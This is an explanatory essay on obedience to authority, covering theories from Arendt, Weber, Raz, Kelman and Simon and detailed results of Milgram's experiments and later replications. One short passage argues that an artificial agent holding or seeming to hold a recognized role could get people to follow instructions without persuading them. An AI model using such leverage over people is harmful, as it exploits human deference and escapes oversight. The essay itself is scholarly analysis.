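# Obedience to authority: how people come to follow instructions they do not endorse

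## How authority differs from persuasion and coercion

A clerk in a company's accounts department prints every invoice and puts it in a binder. The invoices are also in the accounting system, nobody has opened a binder in years, and she thinks the job is a waste of her mornings. She does it because the head of finance asked her to. He did not explain why, and she did not ask. If a colleague from sales had made the same request, she would have wanted to know the reason.

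Obedience to authority means carrying out an instruction because of who gave it, whether or not it seems sensible. Political theorists, philosophers, management scholars and psychologists have all written about it, often without much reference to one another. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* recounts his finding, reported in 1963, that a majority of ordinary Americans would give an innocent person what they took to be strong electric shocks when a scientist ordered it.

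Authority is a recognized standing to give instructions, so that the source of an instruction counts as a reason to follow it. The head of finance has that standing over the clerk, but the colleague from sales does not. Persuasion changes what someone believes or wants through argument, evidence or appeal. The head of finance could have persuaded the clerk by showing her that tax inspectors still ask for paper. Coercion works by force or the threat of a penalty, as it would if he had told her to fill the binders or lose her job. In each case she complies, meaning that she does what the instruction calls for, whatever she thinks of it. Persuasion aims at endorsement, the judgment that the act is right or sensible on its merits, while authority and coercion can secure compliance without it.

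### Arendt and Weber

In *Between Past and Future*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1961) distinguished authority from both coercion and persuasion. "Where force is used, authority itself has failed," she wrote, and she held that argument suspends authority too, since people who argue with each other treat each other as equals. On her account, the person who commands and the person who obeys share a hierarchy that both regard as right and in which each has a settled place, rather than a line of reasoning or a balance of strength. She traced part of the idea to Plato, who wanted an alternative to both persuasion, which Greek cities used in their own affairs, and violence, which they used with foreigners.

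Arendt also thought that authority in this sense had vanished from the modern world. She meant a specific Western form of it, bound up with religion and tradition, and a head of finance would hardly have qualified. Her contrast is useful without the history, and so is her distinction between tyrants and authoritarian governments. A tyrant governs by his own will, whereas an authoritarian government answers to an outside source, such as divine or natural law, against which people can check what it does. On a small scale, the head of finance is in a similar position, because his standing comes from his post and the clerk could in principle ask whether that post entitles him to what he wants.

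The German sociologist Max Weber treated authority as something to observe and count. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined "imperative co-ordination", also translated as "domination", as the probability that a given group of people will obey commands from a given source. He expressly excluded other ways of exercising power or influence. A popular singer may change how millions of people dress without being able to command any of them. Weber thought that rulers never rely on material interest or personal attachment alone and always try to foster a belief in their legitimacy, meaning that whoever gives an instruction is entitled to give it. He distinguished three grounds for this belief: rules and the offices they create, long-standing custom, and the exceptional qualities of a leader. Most reasons for obeying at work, including the clerk's, rest on rules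 and offices.

In Weber's sense, an authority is legitimate if people believe it has the right to command them, even if they are mistaken. Philosophers usually call an authority legitimate only if it really has the right it claims. A fraudster posing as a chief executive has no right to instruct anybody, but he has legitimacy in Weber's sense for as long as the employee believes him.

### Reasons that hold whatever the order says

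Most philosophers accept that a legitimate order adds a content-independent reason to those a person already had, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) traces to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The duty to follow the order comes from its source and form, so it would exist even if the order had asked for something else. The clerk told to fill binders would have had just as good a reason to empty them if told to do that instead. Robert Paul Wolff, a philosopher sceptical of all state authority, similarly defined obedience as doing what someone says because he says it. Milgram used nearly the same words to describe how people behave. In a passage that Abelson, Frey and Gregg quote, he wrote that many people do as they are told "irrespective of the content of the act", provided they think the command comes from a legitimate authority.

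Joseph Raz went further than Hart. Owens's *What Is the Problem with Authority?* starts from Raz's summary of authority: "It removes the decision from one person to another." In Raz's analysis, an order gives a reason to do the act and also a second-order reason, which he called exclusionary, not to act on certain other reasons for or against it. On this account, the clerk leaves her wasted mornings out of the decision, rather than judging that the head of finance's wish outweighs them. Other philosophers find this too strong and treat an order as one more reason, though an unusually weighty one.

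Raz was describing what a legitimate order would have to be, not how people think when they receive one. But the two views suggest different patterns of obedience. If orders are just weighty reasons, people should obey less and less as the harm they are asked to do grows. If orders exclude other reasons, people may hardly consider the harm until something makes them doubt that the order falls within the authority's remit, and then they may abruptly stop obeying. Raz's view does allow for such limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager whose directive displaces the objection that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral.

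The same entry separates theoretical authority from practical authority. A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe something, whereas a manager's directive is a reason to do something. People often confuse the two, and an expert whose advice others always follow can end up directing them without giving an order.

Scholars also disagree about who or what can hold authority. In *The Nature of Authority*, Himma (2024) holds that, by definition, only personal, rationally competent beings issue authoritative directives. If so, a scheduling program probably has no authority of its own, and whoever installed it is giving the orders. Weber's definition makes this an empirical question, since people may treat the program's instructions as binding regardless of what a philosopher would say about their source.

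### Kelman's three processes

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, clearly separated compliance from endorsement in his doctoral research, published in 1953. Seventh-grade pupils received a message about comic books that went against their own views, then wrote essays giving their opinion. Kelman pressed one group hard to side with the message, with firm instructions and an assured reward, and gave another group much more freedom. The pressed group conformed more in its essays. Questionnaires before and after showed that pupils in the freer group changed their minds more, even those whose essays had disagreed with the message. This is a small result, and it concerns only children's opinions about comic books.

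Kelman came to think that two categories were too few, because religious converts and people who had undergone "thought reform" changed their beliefs, but the new beliefs still depended on outside support. To account for these cases, he distinguished three processes by which one person accepts influence from another, a scheme he looks back on in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006).

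| Process | Why the person goes along | What gives the other person power | When the behaviour appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval | Control over things the person needs | When the other person can observe it |
| Identification | To keep up a relationship that is part of how the person sees himself | Attractiveness as someone to be connected with | When the relationship and its role are in mind |
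| Internalization | Because the act fits the person's own values | Credibility, meaning expertise and trustworthiness | Whenever those values bear on the matter |

Kelman tested the last column in an experiment reported in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958). Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as powerful, attractive, credible, or, in the control version, none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires: one that the speaker would see, one with only a reminder of him, and one with neither. As Kelman had predicted, agreement with the powerful speaker depended on whether he would see the answers, and agreement with the attractive speaker depended on whether students were reminded of him. Agreement with the credible speaker depended on neither.

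Kelman uses "compliance" more narrowly than its ordinary sense, which covers following an instruction for any reason. In his sense, the clerk complies only if she wants approval or fears a reprimand. His category of "identification" has caused the most argument since, because one school of psychologists explains obedience as "engaged followership", in which people obey an authority because they identify with it and its purpose.

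Kelman saw legitimate authority as altering all three processes in his scheme rather than adding a fourth. In ordinary influence, people act on their preferences. Even the victim of a threat prefers handing over the money to the alternative. Someone facing a legitimate authority accepts that it has a right to make the demand and feels obliged to meet it. In principle, the authority therefore only has to make clear that the act is required, without convincing anyone that it is preferable. Penalties, group symbols and appeals to shared values can all signal that an instruction is an order and not a suggestion. Kelman added that authorities in practice usually back their demands with some capacity to coerce and some attempt to persuade. The head of finance, for example, probably writes the clerk's appraisal. This mixture makes Arendt's distinction hard to apply to any single real instruction.

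People also differ in which signals they respond to. Kelman and the sociologist Lee Hamilton studied how Americans reacted to the conviction of Lieutenant William Calley for his part in the My Lai massacre during the Vietnam War, and followed up with a survey in Boston in 1976. Respondents who related to the state mainly through its values were more likely to say that they would disobey an illegitimate order and that people are responsible for what they do under orders. Respondents who thought mainly of rules, or of a citizen's role, tended to deny that responsibility. It is unclear how well these answers predict what the same people would do with an officer standing over them.

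### The zone of acceptance

Few people at work ask whether they recognize the authority behind each instruction. Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell telephone company, explained why in 1938. He argued that an order has authority only if its recipient accepts it, which she will do only if she understands it, can carry it out, and believes it consistent with the organization's purpose and her own interests. But each person also has what Barnard called a zone of indifference, a range of orders that she follows without consciously questioning them. Its width depends on how far the rewards of belonging exceed the burdens, so someone who is barely willing to stay in a job will follow very few orders without question.

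Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, adopted the idea and called it the zone of acceptance. In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) wrote that a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets another person's decision guide his behaviour, "irrespective of his own judgment as to the merits of that decision." In his example, a firefighter's officers decide whether he uses a two-inch hose or an extinguisher. Simon saw this as a benefit. It leaves each decision to those with the relevant expertise, and a crew that debated its equipment at every fire would lose buildings. He also observed that authority can be limited to particular matters. A line officer follows the accounting department's rules when requisitioning supplies but takes no orders from it about anything else.

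*A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) explains why someone might agree in advance to obey, by comparing employment with a sale. In a sale, the parties settle beforehand exactly what one will deliver to the other, whereas in employment the worker takes a wage and lets the employer choose the tasks later, within limits. This suits both when the employer cannot yet tell which tasks will be needed and the worker does not much mind which ones are chosen. On this view, the wage partly pays the worker to follow instructions for a time without endorsing them.

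In *The Giving of Orders*, Follett (1925) wanted manager and worker to study the situation together and base the order on what it required. In Arendt's terms, this replaces authority with persuasion. Joint study is harder to arrange in an emergency such as a fire than in an office.

The instruction about the binders is well inside the clerk's zone. Suppose the head of finance now tells her to put last year's date on an invoice so that the annual figures look better. This instruction is outside her zone, so she considers whether it is legal, whether he has cleared it with anyone, and what he will do if she refuses. An instruction is outside the zone if the subordinate weighs its merits, even if she then complies. *The Concept of Authority* uses this point to answer an old objection to Barnard, that authority can hardly rest on the subordinate's consent when the superior has the last word.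 Consent and coercion can coexist because people decide on different grounds inside the zone, where they seldom think about penalties, and at its boundary.

### The argument about a ceiling on persuasion

These distinctions bear on a disagreement about how much an intelligent agent, human or artificial, could get people to do. Some hold that beyond a certain point, better arguments persuade few additional people, and that people who change their opinions often do not change their behaviour. If they are right, an agent that could use only words would have limited influence over a society, even if it were far more intelligent than its members.

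Others reply that changes in opinion are the wrong thing to measure. An agent that holds a recognized role, or that people believe holds one, doesn't need to change anyone's opinion, because the people under it already follow instructions without weighing their merits. For example, a clerk may fill binders as instructed while still thinking they are pointless.

Real cases of obedience can test the two positions only if researchers know who gave the instruction and what made it look legitimate to the person who received it. They also need to know what would have happened to that person for refusing, because if the consequences were severe, coercion may explain the result just as well as authority does. If the person endorsed the act, persuasion or prior conviction may explain it instead. In almost every case some people refuse, so researchers also need to know why those people refused when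 others in the same position obeyed.

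## Milgram's experiments and the variations in which obedience collapsed

Stanley Milgram, then at Yale University, put 780 people through 23 versions of one experiment between August 1961 and May 1962. He varied who gave the instructions, where that person was, who seemed to get hurt and who else was in the room. Participants could refuse and still keep their fee. The share who obeyed to the end ranged from none to more than nine in ten, depending on the version.

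### The procedure

Milgram advertised in a New Haven newspaper for people of all occupations to join a study of memory and learning, paying $4 for an hour plus 50 cents for carfare. The advertisement drew 296 replies, which was too few, so he also wrote to several thousand people from the telephone directory. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), he explains that he passed over Yale students because they were too alike and might have heard about the study from friends. His participants included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers, and in all but one condition they were men.

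Each participant met two people at the laboratory. A 31-year-old biology teacher in a grey technician's coat played the experimenter, and a mild-mannered accountant trained by Milgram posed as a second volunteer. The experimenter said he was studying the effect of punishment on learning, and he had the participant and the accountant draw slips of paper to decide who would teach and who would learn. Both slips read "Teacher", so the participant always became the teacher and the accountant the learner.

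The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and fixed an electrode to his wrist. He sat the participant in front of a shock generator with 30 switches, rising from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The generator was a prop, but every participant first felt a real 45-volt shock from it.

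The participant read out pairs of words and then tested the learner on them. After each wrong answer he had to announce the voltage, press the switch, and move one switch higher for the next mistake. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers to every right one, so the voltage climbed quickly.

In most conditions the participant also heard the learner protest. The learner grunted at 75 volts and shouted at 120 that the shocks were becoming painful. At 150 he demanded to be let out and refused to go on. By 270 he was screaming, and at 300 he said he would give no more answers. The experimenter then told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer. After 330 volts the participant heard nothing from the next room.

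Whenever a participant hesitated, the experimenter responded firmly but politely with a scripted series of four prods. He began with "Please continue" or "Please go on". If that failed, he said "The experiment requires that you continue", then "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on". The session ended when the participant still refused after the fourth prod, which counted as disobedience, or had pressed the 450-volt switch three times, which counted as full obedience.

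The experimenter gave participants hardly any reasons to continue. There was a little persuasion, since he assured them that the shocks would do no lasting damage and the cover story supplied a scientific purpose. But none of his prods explained why they should give another shock to a man who wanted to leave.

### The first result

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, asked 14 Yale psychology students to predict how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. On average they thought that 1.2 would go to 450 volts, and the highest estimate was three. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that psychiatrists expected most people to stop by 150 volts, 4% to reach 300, and about one in a thousand to reach 450. He also asked 110 people how they themselves would behave, and all of them expected to disobey at some point.

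The first condition Milgram published was a mild one, in which the participant never heard the learner's voice. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts and then stopped responding. Of 40 men, 26 went to 450 volts. Nobody stopped before 300. Five stopped after 300, four after 315, and the other five between 330 and 375.

That 65% depends partly on how much Milgram had the learner protest. In pilot studies the learner made no sound, and almost everyone continued to the highest shock, which left Milgram little variation to measure. He added protests so that some people would refuse, and he was surprised by how strong the protests had to be.

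Most of those who obeyed did not seem to endorse what they were doing. Participants sweated, trembled and dug their nails into their skin, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. Some called the shocks stupid and senseless but kept giving them. In a later condition, a man of about fifty whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi thought the learner might be dead and begged the experimenter to check on him. Prozi asked who would take responsibility, the experimenter said he would, and Prozi continued to 450 volts. Milgram later attributed such behaviour to an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as the instrument of someone else's will, though other psychologists dispute this.

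The failed predictions are relevant to the argument about persuasion. The people Milgram consulted assumed that participants would act on their values, and they were probably right about what those values were. Anyone who had surveyed the participants' opinions about shocking an unwilling man would have expected almost all of them to refuse.

### How the rate changed between conditions

Milgram ran 23 variations, most with 40 people and the rest with 20. His book covers 18 of them. For *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry assembled the results of all 23 and checked them against his handwritten data sheets in the Yale archive. The table lists 20 of the variations.

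| Condition | Participants | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner pounds on the wall, no voice | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Learner protests aloud from the next room | 40 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Learner also mentions heart trouble | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Heart trouble, with different actors | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Women as participants | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Participant must force the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 40 | 12 | 30% |
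| Learner agrees only on condition that he can leave | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 40 | 9 | 22.5% |
| Office in Bridgeport, no link to Yale | 40 | 19 | 47.5% |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Ordinary man proposes the levels | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Ordinary man whom the experimenter has put in charge | 20 | 11 | 55% |
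| Two fellow teachers refuse | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Fellow teacher works the switch | 40 | 37 | 92.5% |
| Two experimenters, one of whom takes the learner's place | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 20 | 0 (4 in a second part) | 0% (20%) |
| Experimenter as victim, ordinary man gives orders | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Learner demands more shocks, experimenter forbids them | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The free-choice condition tested whether participants gave strong shocks because they were ordered to or because they enjoyed hurting others and used the laboratory as an excuse. Milgram kept everything else the same but told participants that they could use any switch they liked. The average shock was below 60 volts, too weak to make the learner grunt, and 38 of the 40 participants never went past 150. A wish to hurt the learner therefore does not explain why most participants in the standard version went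 to 450 volts.

Obedience fell as the learner came closer. When he was a few feet away, 40% of participants continued to the end. In the harshest version, the learner refused to put his hand on the shock plate from 150 volts onwards, and the experimenter told the participant to force it down. Twelve of 40 participants still continued to the end. Milgram offered six explanations for the decline, among them empathy, embarrassment at the victim watching them, and the loss of a wall that had put participant and experimenter on one side and the learner on the other, but his design can't separate these explanations.

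Distance from the experimenter, by contrast, reduced obedience. When he gave his first instructions in person, then left the room and gave further orders by telephone, only 9 of 40 participants obeyed fully, compared with 26 when he sat nearby. Several kept pressing the lowest switch while assuring him that they were raising the voltage. Apparently they found it easier to lie to him than to refuse him. This is compliance in Kelman's narrow sense, which lasts only while someone is watching. In related versions, after a participant had refused by telephone, the experimenter could often get the shocks restarted by returning to the room.

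Other people in the room could lower or raise obedience. In one condition, the participant sat with two other teachers, both accomplices. One walked away from the generator at 150 volts and the other at 210, and only 4 of 40 participants went to the end. One participant who quit said that "the thought of stopping didn't enter my mind" until the other two put it there. Participants also saw that nothing bad happened to the men who refused, so some of the obedience in the standard version may have come from a vague fear of what would happen if they refused. Obedience was highest when an accomplice pressed the switch and the participant only read out the words. In that condition, 37 of 40 stayed to the end, and when asked, they said the man at the switch was responsible.

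Milgram left out of his book the condition in which the learner was a friend or relative of the participant. Each participant came with someone he knew, and the staff privately coached that person to play the learner. Three of the 20 participants went to 450 volts. Knowing the learner seems to have made participants much more willing to defy the experimenter, although the acting also differed from other conditions, because these learners had only just been taught how to protest.

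For the Bridgeport condition, Milgram rented a sparsely furnished office in a somewhat run-down building in an industrial city and called the sponsor "Research Associates of Bridgeport". Some participants wondered whether the company was genuine, and one wrote that he should have checked with the police. Nineteen of 40 obeyed fully, compared with 26 in the corresponding version at Yale. Milgram concluded that people may need to see some institution behind a harmful order, but that it need not be a distinguished one. The condition is nevertheless often cited as evidence that obedience depends on a prestigious institution.

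Seven fewer people obeyed in Bridgeport than at Yale, but the number who obeyed also fell by six when Milgram changed only the two actors. With 40 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of leaving Yale runs from about 4 percentage points more obedience to 39 points less. Prestige may therefore have mattered a great deal or not at all. The Bridgeport study still had a man in a technician's coat, a laboratory and a name in the building's directory, so it did not test obedience to an authority with no institution behind it.

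### The conditions in which nobody reached 450 volts

Milgram reports three variations in which no participant obeyed an instruction to continue to the highest shock. In two of them, the experimenter wanted the shocks to stop, and someone else gave the orders to continue. Haslam and colleagues count all 40 people in those two conditions as obedient because they did what the experimenter told them.

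The first of these began normally, but at 150 volts the experimenter told the participant to stop, saying that the learner was reacting badly and had a heart condition. The learner objected that a friend of his had got through the whole series and that stopping would be an affront to his manliness. He insisted that the participant go on, but the experimenter forbade it, and all 20 participants stopped.

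In this variation, the learner demanded more shocks but the experimenter called for a stop, so the demand no longer had authority behind it. It was also the only version in which the learner consented to the shocks. Milgram took the result to mean that participants gave the experimenter more say over the learner's body than the learner had. But the experimenter had also given a medical reason for stopping, and participants may have stopped because they agreed that a man with a weak heart shouldn't be shocked. Milgram admitted that he had changed too much at once to say exactly what caused the result. A better test would have had the experimenter leave the room while the learner asked for more shocks.

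In the second variation, the supposed learner said he was afraid of the shocks and would take part only if he saw someone else go first. The experimenter, claiming to be short of volunteers, agreed to sit in the chair himself. At 150 volts, the experimenter shouted that he had had enough. The learner, now at the experimenter's desk, insisted that the shocks continue because he would have to take the same punishment later. All 20 participants stopped at once, and many ran next door to unstrap the experimenter.

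In this variation, the experimenter sat in the chair and received the shocks while an ordinary man gave the orders. The participants told Milgram that they had stopped out of humanity and would have done so for anybody. He thought they were deceiving themselves and had simply followed the experimenter's orders to stop. His own results support their account more than he allowed. In the condition where an ordinary man proposed the shock levels and an ordinary learner received the shocks, 16 of 20 participants refused to go to the end. When the man then tried to take over the switches, almost all of them protested and five intervened physically. One lifted him out of his seat and threw him into a corner of the laboratory. Most people seem to have been willing to protect a stranger as long as nobody with authority was telling them to continue.

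The third variation is the most informative, because the order to continue still came from an authority. Two experimenters of similar age and height, both in grey coats, took turns giving the instructions. At 150 volts, one told the participant to go on, while the other said that the learner was in pain and they had to stop. Of the 20 participants, one had already quit, 18 stopped when the experimenters disagreed, and one stopped a switch later. Milgram had removed only the agreement among the people in charge, and kept the learner's cries, the laboratory and the pressure to continue the same as before.

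Milgram thought that contradictory orders had paralysed the participants. Some of them tried to work out which experimenter was senior, and one said, "I wish you two would make up your minds." But one of the two experimenters had told them to stop, so a participant who already wanted to leave now had an authority's permission. The record doesn't distinguish him from a participant who was paralysed. To tell them apart, Milgram would have needed a task in which doing nothing let the harm continue.

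The zero for this condition also needs qualifying. Haslam and colleagues found that the condition had two parts, the first of which ended at 150 volts. They analysed the second part because it gave every participant a chance to reach the maximum. Four of the 20 did, which is still far below the usual rate.

In a follow-up, a small change restored obedience. There were again two experimenters, but this time the volunteer due to be the learner had supposedly cancelled, and a coin toss decided which experimenter would take his place. At 150 volts the one in the chair demanded to be let out, while his colleague at the desk told the participant to continue. Thirteen of 20 participants went to 450 volts, the same 65% as when the accountant was in the chair, so the experimenter's coat and title gave him no protection. Milgram compared him to a king in a dungeon, whose commands no longer work because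 he is no longer on the throne. Authority in these sessions depended on the role someone was filling at the time, and participants looked for whoever ranked higher, even slightly.

If nobody in a group of 20 continued, the true rate could still be as high as 17%. But 20 people are enough to rule out chance here. If 65% of people would have continued in one of these situations, the probability that all 20 would stop is less than one in a billion.

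### What predicted obedience across the conditions

Haslam and colleagues set aside the two conditions in which the experimenter ordered a stop. That left 21 conditions and 740 people, of whom 323, or 43.6%, obeyed fully. They coded each condition for 14 features and used logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each feature shifts the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. Eight features made a difference:

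- Explicit orders to raise the shocks increased obedience.
- Disagreement between experimenters reduced it.
- An experimenter who left the room got less of it.
- Orders from a fellow participant, surprisingly, got more of it than orders from a researcher.
- Other teachers who refused reduced it.
- Physical closeness to the learner reduced it.
- A personal tie to the learner reduced it.
- Having someone else press the switch increased it.

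Explicit orders had the strongest effect. Participants went to 450 volts 49% of the time in conditions with explicit orders and 12% in conditions without them. The sex of the participants, the learner's heart trouble and the move to Bridgeport had no reliable effect once the other features were in the model. Features related to the experimenter and those related to the learner explained roughly equal amounts of the variation, so an explanation of obedience based only on the authority leaves out about half of what influenced participants in these experiments.

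The fourth item on the list appears to contradict the idea that people obey because they think someone is entitled to instruct them. Haslam and colleagues warn that the finding may be unreliable. A simpler reason for caution is that only two conditions counted as having an illegitimate authority, and in one of them the experimenter had delegated his authority. In the first, the ordinary man came up with the shock levels on his own, and 4 of 20 participants followed him to the end. In the second, the experimenter had put him in charge before leaving, and 11 of 20 did. The second man had been a fellow volunteer a few minutes earlier, but he now had the experimenter's backing. If the head of finance told the clerk to take instructions from a colleague in sales for the day, she would probably fill binders for him too. Read this way, the two conditions suggest that legitimacy mattered and that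 an authority can pass it on with a brief instruction.

The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments*, a summary by the same researchers, points out that most of Milgram's participants disobeyed. This fairly corrects the popular story that two-thirds of people will electrocute a stranger, but the overall obedience rate of 43.6% depends on which variations Milgram happened to run. A few more groups with an accomplice at the switch would have pushed it above half. The average also includes participants who could choose their own shock level, and those who chose a low one were not disobeying an order.

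Pooling the data cannot fix the flaws in the design, either. Milgram invented conditions as he went along and often changed several things together. Four of the eight features in the regression (disagreement between experimenters, refusal by other teachers, a personal tie and someone else giving the shocks) each occur in only one condition, so the estimated effect of each includes the effects of everything else that was unusual about those sessions. For example, when the two other teachers quit, the participant saw an example of refusal, but he also had to take over their jobs and give the shocks while they watched disapprovingly. Tape recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond his four prods, and some participants doubted that the shocks were real.

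### Why refusals came at 150 volts

The point at which people refused also hints at their reasons. Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, combined the data from eight conditions and found that in every one, refusal was most likely at 150 volts, when the learner first asks to be released. Conditions with less obedience overall had more refusals at 150 volts, but refusals at other voltages showed no such relationship. Participants also did not become more likely to quit as the learner expressed more pain.

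Refusals clustered at a single point instead of rising steadily with the harm, which fits Raz's account of orders better than the view that an order is just one weighty reason. The learner's request may have made people doubt that the experimenter had the authority to give the order. Packer suggests that those who refused thought the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders. In the condition where the learner made no request and only pounded on the wall, nobody stopped at 150 volts, and 9 of the 14 refusals came at 300 and 315 volts, when the pounding began.

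Part of the pattern could be due to who was still taking part. Anyone inclined to refuse would probably do so at the first serious protest, leaving the people least likely to be moved by later screams. The pain may have mattered a good deal to those who had already left.

Milgram also tested more directly whether a right to leave affected obedience. In one condition the learner hesitated before signing the release form and said, in front of the participant, that he would take part only if they let him out when he asked. The experimenter grunted his assent, then ignored the agreement at 150 volts. Sixteen of 40 participants still went to the end, compared with 20 in Milgram's control version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About a quarter of those who refused cited the broken agreement. The rest may have refused simply because the learner asked to leave.

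## Replications of Milgram and the dispute over why people obeyed

Milgram's experiments left many participants badly shaken, and for several decades American ethics boards discouraged or blocked attempts to repeat them. Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, won approval for a version that ended the session early. Elms (2009), a former research assistant of Milgram's, counted Burger's study among the first published attempts at a close replication in the United States in decades.

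### Burger's experiment and the 150-volt limit

Burger (2009) started from the version of Milgram's experiment in which the learner mentions heart trouble and demands to be released at 150 volts. Of Milgram's 40 participants, 33 continued past that point, and 26 of those 33 (79%) went on to 450 volts. Burger reasoned that he could stop everyone at 150 volts, spare them the screaming that followed, and still have a good idea of how far they would have gone.

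Burger recruited 70 adults. He excluded people who knew about Milgram's work, and a clinical psychologist interviewed the volunteers beforehand and turned away anyone the experiment might harm. The sample shock was 15 volts instead of Milgram's 45. Participants were told at least three times that they could leave whenever they liked and keep their $50. The session ended when a participant refused to continue or began to read the next question after hearing the learner demand to be released.

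In the basic version, 28 of 40 participants (70%) were ready to continue. The other 30 first watched a supposed fellow volunteer refuse at 90 volts and then took over the switches, and 19 of them (63%) were ready to continue.

Burger found no reliable difference between the 70% of his participants who continued and the 82.5% who had passed the same point in Milgram's laboratory. But each group had only 40 people, so this is weak evidence that nothing had changed. The rate could have fallen by as much as 31 percentage points since the 1960s, or risen slightly.

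If 70% of people pass 150 volts and 79% of those finish, about 55% of Burger's participants would have gone to the end. But the 79% comes from 33 people in a single condition, so the true share could be from about 60% to 90%, and it describes people in the 1960s. It also depends on what happens after 150 volts. In Milgram's version without a voice, every refusal came after that point. Burger's participants never heard the screams at 270 volts or the silence after 330. His study therefore shows how many people will continue after someone withdraws his consent, but not how many would continue shocking a man who might be dead.

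Elms called the result "Obedience Lite" and questioned how far it replicated Milgram. Miller, in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram"*, was more welcoming. He thought the "150-volt solution", as he called it, could restart a line of research that ethical rules had almost ended.

The refusing volunteer made surprisingly little difference in Burger's study. When Milgram had two fellow teachers walk out, only 4 of 40 participants went to the end. But Burger used one dissenter instead of two, and his dissenter quit before the learner had protested much. Milgram's second teacher did not leave until 210 volts, a point none of Burger's sessions reached, so an effect that built up slowly would not have appeared in Burger's data.

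### Poland, the Netherlands and a French game show

Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (2017), used Burger's shortened procedure with 80 people in Poland, where nobody had tried the experiment before. Ninety per cent pressed the tenth and highest switch. Burger counted people who were ready to go beyond the tenth switch, so this result does not show that Poles are more obedient than Californians. Refusals were about three times as common when the learner was a woman, but the researchers rightly drew no strong conclusion from this because only eight people refused in total (press release, Society for Personality and Social Psychology).

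Both studies kept the scientist and the laboratory, but Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé (2012) replaced them with a game show in *The prescriptive power of the television host*. They hired a Paris television studio, a professional crew and an audience of about 100, and told participants they were helping to test a pilot episode. There was no prize, so nobody could be obeying to win. The participant asked another contestant 27 questions and punished each of the 24 wrong answers with a shock, from 20 volts up to 460. A female host urged on anyone who hesitated, using four prods like Milgram's and a fifth in which she asked the audience to intervene. Unlike Burger, the researchers ran the whole series of shocks. They argued that the willingness to hurt someone is the immoral part, and that stopping at 150 volts only makes researchers more comfortable.

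In this setting, 81% of the contestants obeyed the host, according to a Macmillan psychology textbook. The textbook quotes one contestant as saying, "I wanted to stop the whole time, but I just couldn't."

The researchers expected two changes to lower obedience, and neither did. In one, they told participants that the show would be broadcast. In the other, a production assistant ran on stage at 120 volts and demanded that the game stop because it was immoral. The host dismissed her and carried on. Milgram had found that a second experimenter of equal rank could end almost every session by calling for a stop. The production assistant plainly worked for the host, so her protest did not change who was in charge.

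Before analysing the results, the team could already see that the assistant was having no effect, so they used their last seven participants for a new condition in which the host left the stage at 80 volts. Only 28%, or two of the seven, then continued, according to The Independent's *The electrifying power of game show hosts*. So large a gap from the standard version would occur by chance only about once in eighty tries, and Milgram had found a similar drop when his experimenter gave orders by telephone.

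Beauvois and colleagues distinguish the host's persuasive influence, which other researchers had already documented, from her "prescriptive power", the power to tell people what to do. They think prescriptive power comes from the position the television company has delegated to her and does not depend on her popularity. This resembles the difference between Weber's popular singer and an official.

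The Dutch psychologists Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers moved the experiment into an office in the 1980s. A supposed head of personnel told participants to disturb a job applicant with a series of discouraging remarks during a test, and the applicant failed and lost the chance of a job. Nearly everyone complied. The harm was less frightening than an electric shock, but it was a kind that someone might really do at work.

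Scientific American counts 20 replications around the world, some of them loose. In a survey by the psychologist Thomas Blass, the rate of full obedience ranges from 28% in an Australian study to around 90% elsewhere, with an average between 60% and 70%. High obedience is therefore repeatable, but the rate varies too much for 65% to be treated as a constant of human nature.

### Agentic state, engaged followership and disbelief

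In early notes, Milgram thought that his obedient participants had chosen to cooperate and that each was responsible for his own actions. According to McGill University's account of the experiments, he later came to see them as having submitted. By 1974 he had settled on the agentic state as his explanation.

Milgram argued that humans evolved to live in hierarchies, which work only if members can hand over control to whoever is above them. Family, school and work then reward people for doing so. When someone recognizes an authority, he may shift from acting on his own account to acting as the authority's instrument. He still has a conscience, but it now concerns how well he performs. He feels answerable to the experimenter and no longer feels responsible for what happens to the learner. Small pressures also keep him from stopping, since he has promised to help, refusing would be rude, and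 stopping at 300 volts would mean admitting that 285 was wrong. Milgram thought that participants sweated and trembled because they had not shifted completely, and that anyone who had would have felt no strain.

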